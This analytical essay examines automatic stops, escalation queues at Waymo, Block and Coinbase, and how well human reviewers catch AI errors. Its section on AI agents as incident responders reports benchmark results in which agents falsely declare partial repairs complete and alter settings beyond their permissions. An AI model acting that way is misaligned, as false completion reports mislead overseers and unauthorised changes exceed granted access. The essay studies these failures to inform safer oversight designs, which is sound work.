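A low limit interrupts legitimate business, and a high one lets more harm through. Suppose a false stop costs F, and letting a real fault run until people deal with it costs H more than stopping at once. If p is the chance that a suspicious signal is a real fault, stopping is worthwhile when

pH > (1 − p)F, or p > F / (F + H)

If a false stop costs $200,000 and people would take five minutes to end a fault that loses money as fast as Knight's did, H is about $50m. The software should then stop whenever the chance of a real fault exceeds 0.4%. This break-even chance is higher when people respond faster. If they could respond in 30 seconds, H would be about $5m and the break-even chance almost 4%.

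An exposure limit has to work for ordinary days as well. Imagine a firm whose normal trading exceeds $50m on ten days a year, with each doubling of the limit making false stops ten times rarer. A runaway fault occurs once in five years and costs 7% of the exposure at which it stops:

| Limit | False stops a year | Yearly cost of false stops | Yearly cost of faults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50m | 10 | $2m | $0.7m | $2.7m |
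| $100m | 1 | $0.2m | $1.4m | $1.6m |
| $200m | 0.1 | $0.02m | $2.8m | $2.8m |
| $400m | 0.01 | under $0.01m | $5.6m | $5.6m |
| None, and a 45-minute response | 0 | 0 | $92m | $92m |

The best limit here is about $100m, but even the worst of the four costs far less than having no limit. A firm that can't agree on the right number would do well to pick a rough one and connect it to the order flow.

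Someone also has to maintain the limit. People notice each false stop but not the harm that a strict limit prevents, so they steadily push to loosen it. Citigroup tripled one of its thresholds during the market turmoil of 2020 and did not review it afterwards.

A better signal can avoid much of this compromise. The SEC noted that Knight had no control to compare the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. A router should never keep buying shares for an order that has already been filled, so a stop based on that comparison would almost never interrupt normal trading. Another part of Knight's software detected that the orders had been filled but did not pass that information to SMARS.

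### What a stop leaves for people to do

Automatic stopping works best when the stopped system is safe and stopping it causes little disruption. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown in those cases, but pointed out that some systems, such as an aircraft in flight, have to be stabilised instead. Many business systems fall between these two cases. When the British flight-planning system shut itself down, the shutdown protected safety but left engineers with an urgent repair that took six hours.

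Stopping a system automatically also doesn't help when the harm comes from the system failing to do its job. Optus's gateway harmed people because it had stopped carrying their emergency calls. The equivalent protection would have been an automatic reversal, with software making test calls after each upgrade and undoing the change if the calls failed. This is practical when engineers know which change to undo. Otherwise somebody has to diagnose the fault, and some companies now want AI to do that too.

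### AI agents as first responders

Boris Tane, who is building a product for this purpose, proposes in *On-Call Is Now Theatre* (2026) that AI agents answer every operational alert before any engineer does. Tane argues that companies set alert thresholds high because each alert may wake someone up. Agents could check alerts without waking anyone, so a company could monitor thousands of weak signals that it now ignores. The agents would close false alarms and explain why, investigate the rest and repair what they could. They would page a person only for something new, with the evidence ready.

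Having an agent review alerts would remove the wait for somebody to open them, and an agent does not get bored after 500 false ones. Tane suggests that teams test the idea on their noisiest alert for two weeks, counting how often engineers reach a conclusion that the agent did not. This test is too easy to pass, because if one alert in 57 is real, an agent that dismissed every alert would be right 56 times out of 57.

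Companies that already use agents report faster diagnosis. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent system that has supported several thousand incidents at Meta. The system found the exact cause in 45% of the investigations scored and pointed in a useful direction in 60%. Half the time, its first useful hypothesis came within seven minutes. Incidents in which engineers had its help took about 52% less time from detection to mitigation. Meta did not assign the help at random, so differences between the incidents or the teams may explain part of that gap.

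Anthropic's model Claude is the first responder when the company's software tests and releases fail. Anthropic's *Claude on call* puts the median time to a first analysis at 14 minutes, but gives no figure for how often the analysis is right. Meta's engineers still decide on mitigation, and Anthropic's review most of the fixes that Claude proposes. Seven or 14 minutes may well be quicker than assembling the right experts, but Knight was losing $10m a minute. An agent like this could speed up the diagnosis after an automatic stop, but could not replace the stop.

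Average accuracy also hides a large difference between easy and hard cases. *OpsAgent* (2025) describes an agent system that handled 10,492 incidents at the computer maker Lenovo in 53 days and diagnosed 84% of them correctly. It was right on 97% of routine incidents, such as full disks, which made up 70% of the total, but on only 54% of the rest. About seven in eight of its errors were in the hard cases, where an engineer is least able to spot a wrong answer. Even a correct diagnosis may lack support. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that in about 30% of cases OpenAI's GPT-5 named the right cause without collecting the evidence to confirm it.

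### When agents make the repairs

Under Tane's proposal, agents would change the system as well as diagnose problems. In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) tested agents' ability to make such changes by planting faults in running copies of business software and giving the agents an hour to repair them. A repair passed only if the service recovered under continuing traffic, the fix lasted and the agent stayed within its permissions. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed 64.3% of the time at its best setting.

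Agents made every change in the reference solution in 1,638 attempts, but 672 of those attempts still failed. In about half of the 672, the agent declared the job finished before the service had recovered. Most of the others failed a safety check, often because the agent kept making changes and undid its own repair. Of all 1,948 failures, 448 involved a change to a setting the agent had no permission to alter.

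The most worrying result for Tane's plan is how agents handled partial repairs. On tasks with several faults, agents made only some of the necessary changes in 595 attempts and declared 549 of them complete. Only 15 of the 595 passed. An agent meant to page a person when it is stuck will not do so if it has declared the task complete. However, the benchmark did not test whether agents would ask for help, and an independent check on the system's health could catch many of these mistakes.

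In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) injected about 60 overlapping faults over an hour. Each fault lasted four to twelve minutes, and an agent got credit for a repair only while the fault was active. None of the ten methods they tested repaired more than 2.4% of the faults in time. One agent found the right fix on its fourth attempt, two minutes before the fault ended, which was too late for the fix to take effect.

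Some agents left users worse off than if nobody had acted. In the worst case, users met 50% more failed or slow requests than with no intervention. One agent also did worse under heavier load, completely resolving 16.7% of faults in runs with five faults, 6.7% in runs with ten, and none in the full-length runs. The shorter runs differed in other ways, but the pattern suggests that replacing people with agents does not by itself eliminate overload. Tian and colleagues used relatively cheap models and a deliberately harsh schedule, so stronger models in ordinary conditions should do better.

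Lorin Hochstein, who also criticised the Optus review, expects agents to resolve many incidents. The objection in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) concerns the incidents they can't resolve. Agents are extremely complex control systems, and they can behave in ways that no colleague would. Tane assumes that an agent that can't resolve an incident will call a person. Hochstein fears that it will first try several repairs and make things worse. People would then join late and have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents did. They might even have to work against agents that are still making changes.

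People can also make bad repairs under pressure, as Knight's engineers did when they spread the fault to seven more servers, so agents' mistakes should be compared with people's. Fu and colleagues cite a test on live databases, DBA-Bench, in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of scenarios and the best automated system 17.9%. An agent can also make many more changes than a person before anyone notices.

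The throttle from trading offers a partial remedy. A company could disable an agent after two repairs that fail to restore the service, as measured by separate monitoring, and page a person at once. That person would inherit two changes to untangle instead of twenty. (Whether people should approve each of an agent's actions beforehand is a separate question.)

### The hardest cases and the least practice

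Bainbridge's larger argument was that automation leaves the remaining operators less prepared for the work they still have to do. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to operators, who then lose the practice that would prepare them for those tasks. Skills fade without use, and people find it harder to recall knowledge they seldom need. An operator who takes over suddenly also lacks a feel for the current state of the process. Bainbridge observed that operators who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to develop this feel.

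AI responders would have the same effect. An engineer who used to handle five incidents a week, and now sees only the 3% that agents can't resolve, would get one about every seven weeks. These incidents would be harder than the old ones and would reach the engineer only after the agents had failed to fix them. This might cause little trouble at first, because experienced engineers would still remember the work. Bainbridge warned that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

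Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control. For example, an agent that restarts a failing program every hour may keep customers happy while the underlying fault gets worse. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems monitor unusual changes and fail obviously. For an operations team, that could mean alerting people to the number of repairs an agent makes, even when every repair succeeds.

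To preserve skills, Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impossible. PagerDuty, which sells incident-management software, makes a similar case for engineers who work with AI agents, and points out that aviation made simulator time and manual flying compulsory. Lenovo's system handled about 139 routine incidents a day, so reserving one in twenty for engineers would give them about seven a day to work on unaided. This would keep them familiar with the systems but slow the repair of some minor faults. Routine incidents are poor preparation for a fault nobody has seen before, and no simulator can reproduce one. For such faults, Bainbridge recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies, and thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training.

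## Would more staff have cleared the queue in time?

A system that stops for human help when it is uncertain needs either a safe place to stop or a quick answer. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, driverless taxis stopped in junctions and traffic lanes while the staff meant to help them fell behind. If the problem was too few staff, a larger team should have prevented this. Escalation queues at the payments company Block and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase are a useful comparison because they also overflowed, but over months and years.

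### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. In ambiguous situations, the car sends a question to a remote assistance team. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), these staff do not drive the cars or watch them continuously. The software can accept or reject their advice.

On 20 December a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation first and wait where they are until somebody replies. Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. The city's transport agency replied in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Together they give this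 timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From noon | Some signals go dark, and Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because some of its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise far above normal, and replies slow down |
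| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:43 to 5:53 p.m. | A dispatcher waits on hold while a Waymo car blocks a fire crew's route |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives its largest number of reports about driverless cars |

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, which the company published three days later, emphasises that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. According to the filing, 829 vehicles were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m., and they logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, described these stops as over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but with only 829 vehicles in the area, at least 764 of the stops must have been repeats.

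The counts of crossings and stops are compatible, because a car that waited ten minutes for a reply and then drove on could count towards both. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving away by itself. Waymo also points out that some stops had other causes, such as congestion. SFCTA reports that somebody had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases.

### The phone line and the recovery crews

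Waymo had three escalation queues that evening: requests for guidance from cars, phone calls from emergency services, and stranded cars that needed a crew. Extra staff would have helped some of these more than others.

The effect of more staff is easiest to judge for the phone line. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., the city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The calls averaged about half an hour of phone time per hour, so a few dedicated staff could have answered nearly all of them immediately, unless many other people were calling the same number.

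The hotline had failed before. SFMTA reports that on 8 June 2025 dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without an effective response, and that Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message. There was no blackout that time. Two failures in just over six months suggest that the line had too few people, and the obvious remedy is to hire or reassign staff.

A faster hotline might not have saved the ambulance much time. City staff first asked Waymo to move the car at 5:28 p.m., and at 5:55 they called again to ask when a field team would arrive. By then the delay depended on how soon a crew could get there, presumably through the same traffic as everyone else. More crews would have helped if they had already been spread around the city. The Voice of San Francisco reports that one possibility raised at a city hearing in March 2026 was for Waymo to work with companies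 such as DoorDash, whose delivery workers are already on the streets, to help stalled cars.

### How many remote staff would have been enough?

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles worldwide, or about one for every 43. In KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), Myrna Melgar, a member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, described the company's support as "adequate for the day-to-day" but not for disasters.

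Suppose 300 cars send a question at almost the same moment, 30 remote staff are free and each reply takes a minute. The last car gets its reply after ten minutes. Doubling the number of free staff would cut this to five minutes. Cutting it to one minute would take 300 free staff, and to keep the extra 270 on duty round the clock, Waymo would need over 1,100 more employees on 40-hour weeks. Almost all of them would have nothing to do on a normal day. Software that let nine cars in ten cross without a question would also cut the wait to one minute, with the original 30 staff.

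This example somewhat understates the case for hiring, because a company can keep a reserve that it calls in when needed. NATS faced a similar choice between permanent cover and a quicker way to summon help for Britain's flight-planning system. Waymo had time to call in a reserve on 20 December, since traffic signals had been dark since noon and requests did not surge until about five. At the March hearing, Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, said that the company analyses demand for remote assistance in detail and can increase the supply to match. If it could already do so in December, it failed partly because it did not notice soon enough that the evening would need more people.

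*Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. This would help in a blackout that spreads over an afternoon, but an earthquake could stop hundreds of cars within a minute or two, before any backup operators had logged in.

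Early replies may also reduce the queue by more than the simple arithmetic implies, because stalled cars can lead to more requests. Smith noticed in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others. If each delayed car leads to an average of half a further request, 300 initial requests become 600 in total. If it leads to one or more, the queue keeps growing until cars leave the streets. A few extra staff at the start could then prevent a large backlog later.

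Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, also suspects that how companies sort and assign requests can cause worse delays than a lack of staff alone. In a jam, a team that answers requests in order of arrival may reply to a car stuck at the back before the one at the front. A rule that picks out the front car could help more than adding ten people. Smith was speculating from the wider industry, but Waymo has since told the city that it is creating a triage system for operational problems.

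A competing explanation is that the cars lost their connection. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that mobile service failed and cut cars off from their base. This may well be why some cars stopped, but it doesn't explain the backlog well, since a car without a connection cannot add a question to the queue. Neither account explains why firefighters had to move a car at 2:20 p.m., nearly three hours before the surge.

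### Suspending the service earlier

Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune that the blackout exposed an "operational management failure". In Koopman's view, Waymo could not help so many cars at once and should have suspended its service as soon as they began having trouble.

Waymo took about 55 minutes from the surge to the suspension. Sam Cooper, who manages its incident response programme, told the hearing that the company's protocol was to get riders to their destinations, so it did not immediately cancel trips. The Voice of San Francisco reported that the electricity company had also been too optimistic about when power would return.

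Suspending service at about 3 p.m. would have helped much more than suspending it at 5 p.m. At 3 p.m., Waymo was already recalling some cars and, by its own account, they could still cross dark signals without much delay. Most of the chance to intervene had passed before the queue became visibly long. The ambulance set out only 14 minutes after 5 p.m., and empty cars would still have had to cross dark junctions to reach a depot. Reports to the city peaked after the actual suspension.

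Where a car waits also matters, because a ten-minute wait that would annoy a passenger at the kerb can delay an ambulance in a junction. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven companies by US senator Edward Markey's office, records that several of them said their cars often pull over if they can't communicate with remote staff in time. Engineers call this kind of stable stopped state a minimal risk condition. Smith has pushed for four years to set a minimum standard for it in the industry's definitions, and has argued that a system that pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, may deserve a lower rating for autonomy. Pulling over gives the operations team more time to intervene, although a car in gridlock may have nowhere to go.

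### What Waymo changed

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of questions from its cars. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context, so they request fewer confirmations. It also added an internal alert for sudden increases in questions about dark signals, so that staff can act sooner. Waymo told the March hearing that it had given hotline dispatchers more training and improved staffing for major incidents, but Cooper could not say how many people it had added.

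When Waymo eliminates a question, it also removes a human check. The company introduced the confirmations as a precaution in its early deployment, and whether it can safely drop them depends on how often staff prevented a mistake. The checks mostly caused delay if staff replied "go ahead" 999 times in 1,000, but removing them would increase the danger if staff stopped a dangerous crossing one time in 20. Human advice can also cause mistakes. Markey's office cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker.

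The blackout software addresses only one cause of a surge. On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for the Independence Day fireworks, and the city again had gridlock involving Waymo cars. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) describes a letter in which Mayor Daniel Lurie cited reports that the manual overrides for public safety staff had not worked as designed. Lurie asked California to set standards, including proof that driverless fleets can cope with large incidents. Waymo said it had successfully supported some of the city's biggest events. The incident is weak evidence about staffing because it is unclear whether Waymo's remote staff were overloaded that evening, but it suggests that fixing the cars' behaviour at dark signals left other causes of gridlock in place.

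### Block's two-year backlog

The queue at Cash App, Block's money-transfer service, built up much more slowly. Monitoring software flags transactions that might involve money laundering, and analysts decide which ones to report to the authorities. In April 2025 New York's Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) fined Block $40m. NYDFS's *Consent Order* records that unreviewed alerts grew from about 18,000 in 2018 to over 169,000 by 2020. Block did not admit the findings, according to American Banker's *New York fines Block for Cash App anti-money-laundering lapses* (2025).

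If the backlog grew evenly over two years, Block received about 290 more alerts each working day than it closed. At 20 alerts a day each, about 15 more analysts would have stopped the growth, and another 34 could have cleared the backlog of 169,000 in a year. The figure of 20 is an assumption, and the gap was probably wider at the end than at the beginning. But hiring even several times as many analysts would have been an ordinary recruitment problem for a company of Block's size, and all of them would have had alerts to review from the first day.

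NYDFS attributes the backlog partly to Block's failure to predict how customer growth would affect the number of alerts and its staffing needs. New monitoring tools also generated more alerts. A company that buys more sensitive monitoring tools has to budget for people to review the extra alerts, or suspicious cases will sit unreviewed in the queue.

Between February 2021 and September 2022, an average of 70 days passed between an alert at Block and the start of an investigation, and 129 days between an alert and the report to the authorities. Some reports came more than a year after the alert. Block's procedures gave analysts 60 days to review an alert and recommend whether to report it, so the average investigation began ten days after that deadline.

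On those averages, 59 of the 129 days came after someone had started on the case. Hiring would have most directly shortened the 70 days before that. It might also have shortened the later 59 if analysts were slow because they had too many cases open, but the work itself may have needed simplifying too.

Block could also have reduced the number of alerts by limiting how many accounts each customer could open. One of its reports covered 91 people who held 16,811 accounts, and a Russian criminal network of about 25 to 30 people opened 8,359. Block has since introduced such a limit and hired more compliance staff. The limit reduces the workload without removing a check, because it stops criminals from opening some of the accounts that would produce alerts.

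### How Coinbase cleared its queue

Hiring quickly to clear a backlog can go wrong, as it did at Coinbase. During the cryptocurrency boom, its customers' monthly transactions rose to 25 times their January 2020 level by November 2021. By the end of 2021 it had more than 100,000 unreviewed alerts, many of them months old. NYDFS's *Consent Order* (2023) attributes the backlog largely to a lack of compliance staff and a failure to predict or manage the growing volume.

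Coinbase hired more than 1,000 contractors to "burn through" the backlog, and in April 2022 it reported to NYDFS that the problem was resolved. The result would have looked like a complete success on a chart of queue length.

But Coinbase's own quality reviews had found serious problems by March. Coinbase asked an audit firm to check the work of three contractors, which had together cleared about 73,000 alerts. More than half of the alerts in the firm's sample failed the check. One contractor's failure rate was 96% in a sample of 186 alerts of one kind, and another's was 73% on one kind of alert. Coinbase decided to re-review about 52,000 alerts, roughly 11,000 cleared by the first contractor and 41,000 by the second. So up to about half of the backlog that Coinbase had declared gone needed a second review.

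A contractor might fail a quality check because of poor documentation, without having missed a crime. These figures also don't represent everyone who worked on the backlog, because Coinbase had chosen three contractors it was already worried about. Still, NYDFS found that a substantial portion of the contractors' work was "rife with errors". It also found examples of possible money laundering and drug trafficking that Coinbase should have identified but initially missed because of the backlog.

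The order describes problems with how Coinbase ran the project. Its training could not cope with so many people, and it did not properly track who attended. Contractors' quality checks did not always meet Coinbase's standard, and at first the company had no system for auditing them. If 1,000 people clear 100,000 alerts, each handles only 100 on average, which leaves little time to learn from mistakes. A smaller group working for longer would probably have done better, though suspicious customers could have kept trading in the meantime. Coinbase would have avoided that choice if it had started hiring a year earlier.

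Reviewers would have reached some cases too late even without a queue. In spring 2021 a fraudster opened a Coinbase account in a company's name and used an online form to raise its daily withdrawal limit fiftyfold. The fraudster then moved more than $150m into the account in one day, converted it to cryptocurrency and immediately sent it elsewhere. Coinbase learned of this six days later from the company's bank, and investigators eventually recovered the money. An analyst would have had to act within minutes or hours, so a hard block on large withdrawals from an unused account would have been a much better defence than more reviewers.

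### Telling a shortage from a surge

A company can usually tell a steady shortage from a surge by looking at its queue at the quietest time of the week. If the backlog at 4 a.m. on Sunday grows every month, more work is arriving than the team can handle, and the company needs more staff or fewer cases. If the queue empties most nights and overflows a few times a year, permanent hires will mostly sit idle, and it will help more to cut unnecessary requests, have the system pause at a safer point and keep reserve staff on call.

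Many teams will be short-staffed both on normal days and during surges. A team that is already busy on a normal day has little spare capacity when a surge comes, so waits lengthen quickly, as queueing formulas show. No realistic number of permanent staff could have answered every Waymo car at once, but critics may still be right that the company had too few. Its published figures are not enough to tell whether it did.

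At a conference in January 2026, Waymo's representative declined to tell state officials how many times its cars had stopped, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The company released the number three weeks later. At the March hearing, according to SFCTA, it would not disclose how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic, its ratio of remote operators to operating vehicles, or when it would increase capacity. The worldwide figures of 70 staff and 3,000 vehicles were already public, but they do not show how many people were free to respond to San Francisco's cars on the evening of the blackout.

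The number of requests is also missing, because all seven companies that Markey's office questioned refused to disclose how often remote staff assist their cars. Without that number and the average time a reply takes, nobody outside the companies can calculate a team's utilisation.

To settle the matter, Waymo would need to publish the number of requests in each five-minute period, how many staff were on duty and how many of them were busy, how long cars waited for a reply, and how long each reply took. It would also need to give the duration and location of each stop, which SFMTA wants for emergency planning. Different explanations would leave different traces in these records:

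| What the records show | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Long waits on ordinary evenings as well | Steady shortage of staff |
| Short waits until about 5 p.m., then every remote worker busy | Surge |
| Requests waiting while some staff were free | Poor triage or assignment |
| Quick replies, but cars that did not move | Cars blocking each other, or software rejecting the advice |
| Stopped cars from which no request arrived | Lost connections |

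For money-laundering alerts, the equivalent would be the number of alerts a company receives and closes each month, the age of those still open, and the share of closed alerts that fail an independent quality check. The last figure is essential because without it, Coinbase's backlog would have seemed to end in April 2022.

Companies have some reason to keep such data private. Competitors could learn how much human help a rival's cars need, and Waymo still claims confidentiality for the stoppage data in its quarterly reports. Waymo also argues that raw counts can mislead, because only an expert who reviews each stop can be sure whether the car needed help. Both concerns are weaker for a single emergency. Experts from Waymo and the city could review the stops of 20 December together, as SFMTA proposes, and competitors would learn little from that evening's request figures because Waymo has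 since changed its fleet's software.

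## Do reviewers with enough time catch the errors?

Coinbase's contractors reached every alert in the backlog, but when an audit firm checked a sample of their work, much of it failed. A reviewer who gets a case in time still has to notice the system's errors and avoid overturning its correct decisions.

Both kinds of mistake matter. Suppose a system gets a share e of its cases wrong, and a reviewer corrects a share c of those errors but wrongly changes a share o of the correct decisions. Review reduces the number of errors only if

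ce > o(1 − e), or e > o / (c + o)

A reviewer who corrects 80% of errors and spoils 5% of correct decisions reduces the total number of errors only if the system is wrong more than about 6% of the time. If the software gets 199 refunds out of 200 right, this reviewer will fix four errors in every thousand refunds and create about fifty. The review may still be worthwhile if the original errors are far more costly than the needless changes. A high number of overrides doesn't show that review is working, because reviewers may be overriding correct decisions.

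### Professionals with a biased adviser

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) tested whether professionals would stop an AI from discriminating. The researchers, most of them at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose one applicant to hire or lend to from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier completed timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had done.

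A third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest had advice from a "generic" AI that used both, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told people which AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. Those who decided alone tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians.

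The professionals often went against the AI's advice, though. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a shorter account of the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, reports that they picked the applicant the AI preferred only about 55% of the time, even when it graded that applicant two points higher. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Their reluctance probably kept some of the generic AI's bias out of their decisions. But they were just as reluctant to follow the fair AI, and the generic AI's small influence was still enough to reverse the direction of the discrimination.

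In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals described their role as representing their employer's view and showed no willingness to challenge company guidelines. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had turned out well. A general warning seems to be a poor substitute for such guidance, though it can have some effect. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* reports experiments in which non-experts on a simulated medical task adopted less of an AI's bias after being warned that it could err. But the professionals in Italy and Germany had a more specific warning and still let bias through.

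### What more time changes

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) varied the time pressure. They asked 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI's estimates on the screen. In both rounds, a ten-second countdown ran for half of the images.

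The researchers also looked at whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the level that a common genetic test requires. They counted the cases in which an expert had been on the correct side alone and moved to the wrong side with the AI's incorrect advice:

| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
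| Correct judgments overturned after wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those overturned cases | 19.4 | 27.8 |

Without the countdown, the experts followed wrong advice no less often, but the resulting errors were smaller. They also gave the AI's figure somewhat more weight with the countdown than without it. With only 19 cases in each condition, the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference in frequency. Rosbach and colleagues also point out that pathologists' time pressure usually comes from a large caseload, which a countdown may not reproduce.

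The rate of about 7% looks low partly because it is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right. When experts crossed the 25% line to agree with the AI, 38 changes were for the worse and 29 for the better. Yet the AI reduced the average error, so a laboratory that tracked only average accuracy would see an improvement and not notice that experts had changed some correct judgments to wrong ones.

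People who choose to take longer do not necessarily catch more errors. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants with more at stake deliberated longer but tended to defer more to an AI that was wrong. Although this was a trend rather than a firm result, it is a reason to be wary of using review time as a measure of scrutiny, because a worried reviewer may spend that time looking for reasons to agree.

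A much larger experiment also found only a loose link between time and accuracy. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 online workers check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The workers spent an average of 55 seconds on a screen whether they judged it correctly or not. When the researchers adjusted for workers' age, attitudes and other characteristics, they found that slower workers missed fewer errors but also rejected more correct figures. Workers chose their own pace, so the slower ones may simply have been more careful.

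### Errors that reviewers can and can't see

The kind of error made a much bigger difference in Beck and colleagues' experiment. Workers caught 82% of the errors where the supposed AI had mixed up digits, and 77% of those where it had copied a number from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors where the number was in the right place but broke a rule for what counted as a valid figure, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen.

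A reviewer can spot a wrong digit by comparing two numbers, but to spot a broken rule they have to understand the rule and realise that it applies. More time helps them do that only if they know what to look for. The three colleagues who reviewed Nokia's procedure before the Optus outage had the harder kind of check, because the error was a missing step and nothing on the page was wrong.

Workers who had to type in the correct figure when they rejected one also missed more errors than those who only had to click "incorrect". But they rejected fewer correct figures, so the overall effect was small. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no difference, perhaps because it was only 75 pence. Workers who were sceptical of AI did better than enthusiasts, mainly because they let fewer errors through.

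Even an obvious error can survive review. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise marked 5 out of 10. A list beside it showed which of the five answers were correct, so teachers could easily work out the fair mark, which was 8 for some teachers and 2 for others. The researchers told half the teachers that a colleague had given the 5 and the other half that an AI had.

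When the 5 was three points too harsh, teachers who thought a colleague had given it still chose marks an average of 1.4 points from the fair one, leaving almost half the error in place. For teachers who thought an AI had given it, the average was 1.6 points. In the researchers' regression, the gap between the two groups was 0.3 points, which made the remaining error 22% larger under the AI label. When the 5 was too generous, the label made no clear difference. Seeing an existing mark influenced the teachers' own marks more than being told it came from an AI.

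Expertise only partly protects reviewers from wrong AI advice. A study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the last 40 images, probably far more often than a hospital would tolerate, so the study shows how strongly advice can influence readers but not how often it would mislead them in practice. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors given only an AI's label answered wrongly 66% of the time when the label was wrong, compared with 75.5% for members of the public.

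### The child-welfare screeners

The best-known evidence that reviewers can catch a system's errors comes from the child-abuse hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In August 2016 the county gave its call screeners a tool that scored each family's risk from 1 to 20, to help them decide which calls to send for investigation. A technical fault, discovered later, had distorted some scores, mainly because database searches wrongly returned zeros. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the screeners' decisions with both the scores they saw and the scores they should have seen.

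The screeners were less likely to follow a recommendation when its score was wrong, even in the highest-risk cases, where they needed a supervisor's approval to close a case without an investigation.

The screeners were well placed to judge cases independently of the tool's score. They knew what the caller had said, information the tool did not have, and they could open the administrative records behind the score. They also had the discretion to decide most cases. A screener who heard a worrying account and found a troubling family history could correctly send an investigator despite a low score, even without realising that the software was faulty.

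This evidence is limited because most of the distorted scores were close to the correct ones, so the fault was a mild test of the screeners. De-Arteaga and colleagues also judged the screeners' decisions against the recalculated score, which shows whether screeners resisted the fault but not whether they protected the right children.

Later work on the same tool broadly supports the screeners. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, found that the tool alone would have produced larger racial disparities than the screeners did. However, *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes earlier research in which screeners received little information about how the tool worked, thought it unreliable and made a game of guessing its scores. They may have overridden it partly out of general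 distrust. But they did not reject correct and incorrect scores equally often, as they would have if distrust were the only reason.

The strongest later study is a randomised trial in another American county. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) followed 4,681 reports of possible abuse. Teams of about five social workers decided which families to investigate, and could consult a similar risk score for a randomly selected group of the reports. In that group, hospital admissions of children for injuries were 21% lower, although the teams investigated no more families overall. The workers did not simply follow the scores. Notes of their discussions suggest that the tool reduced the work of searching family histories and drew their attention to recent changes in the family.

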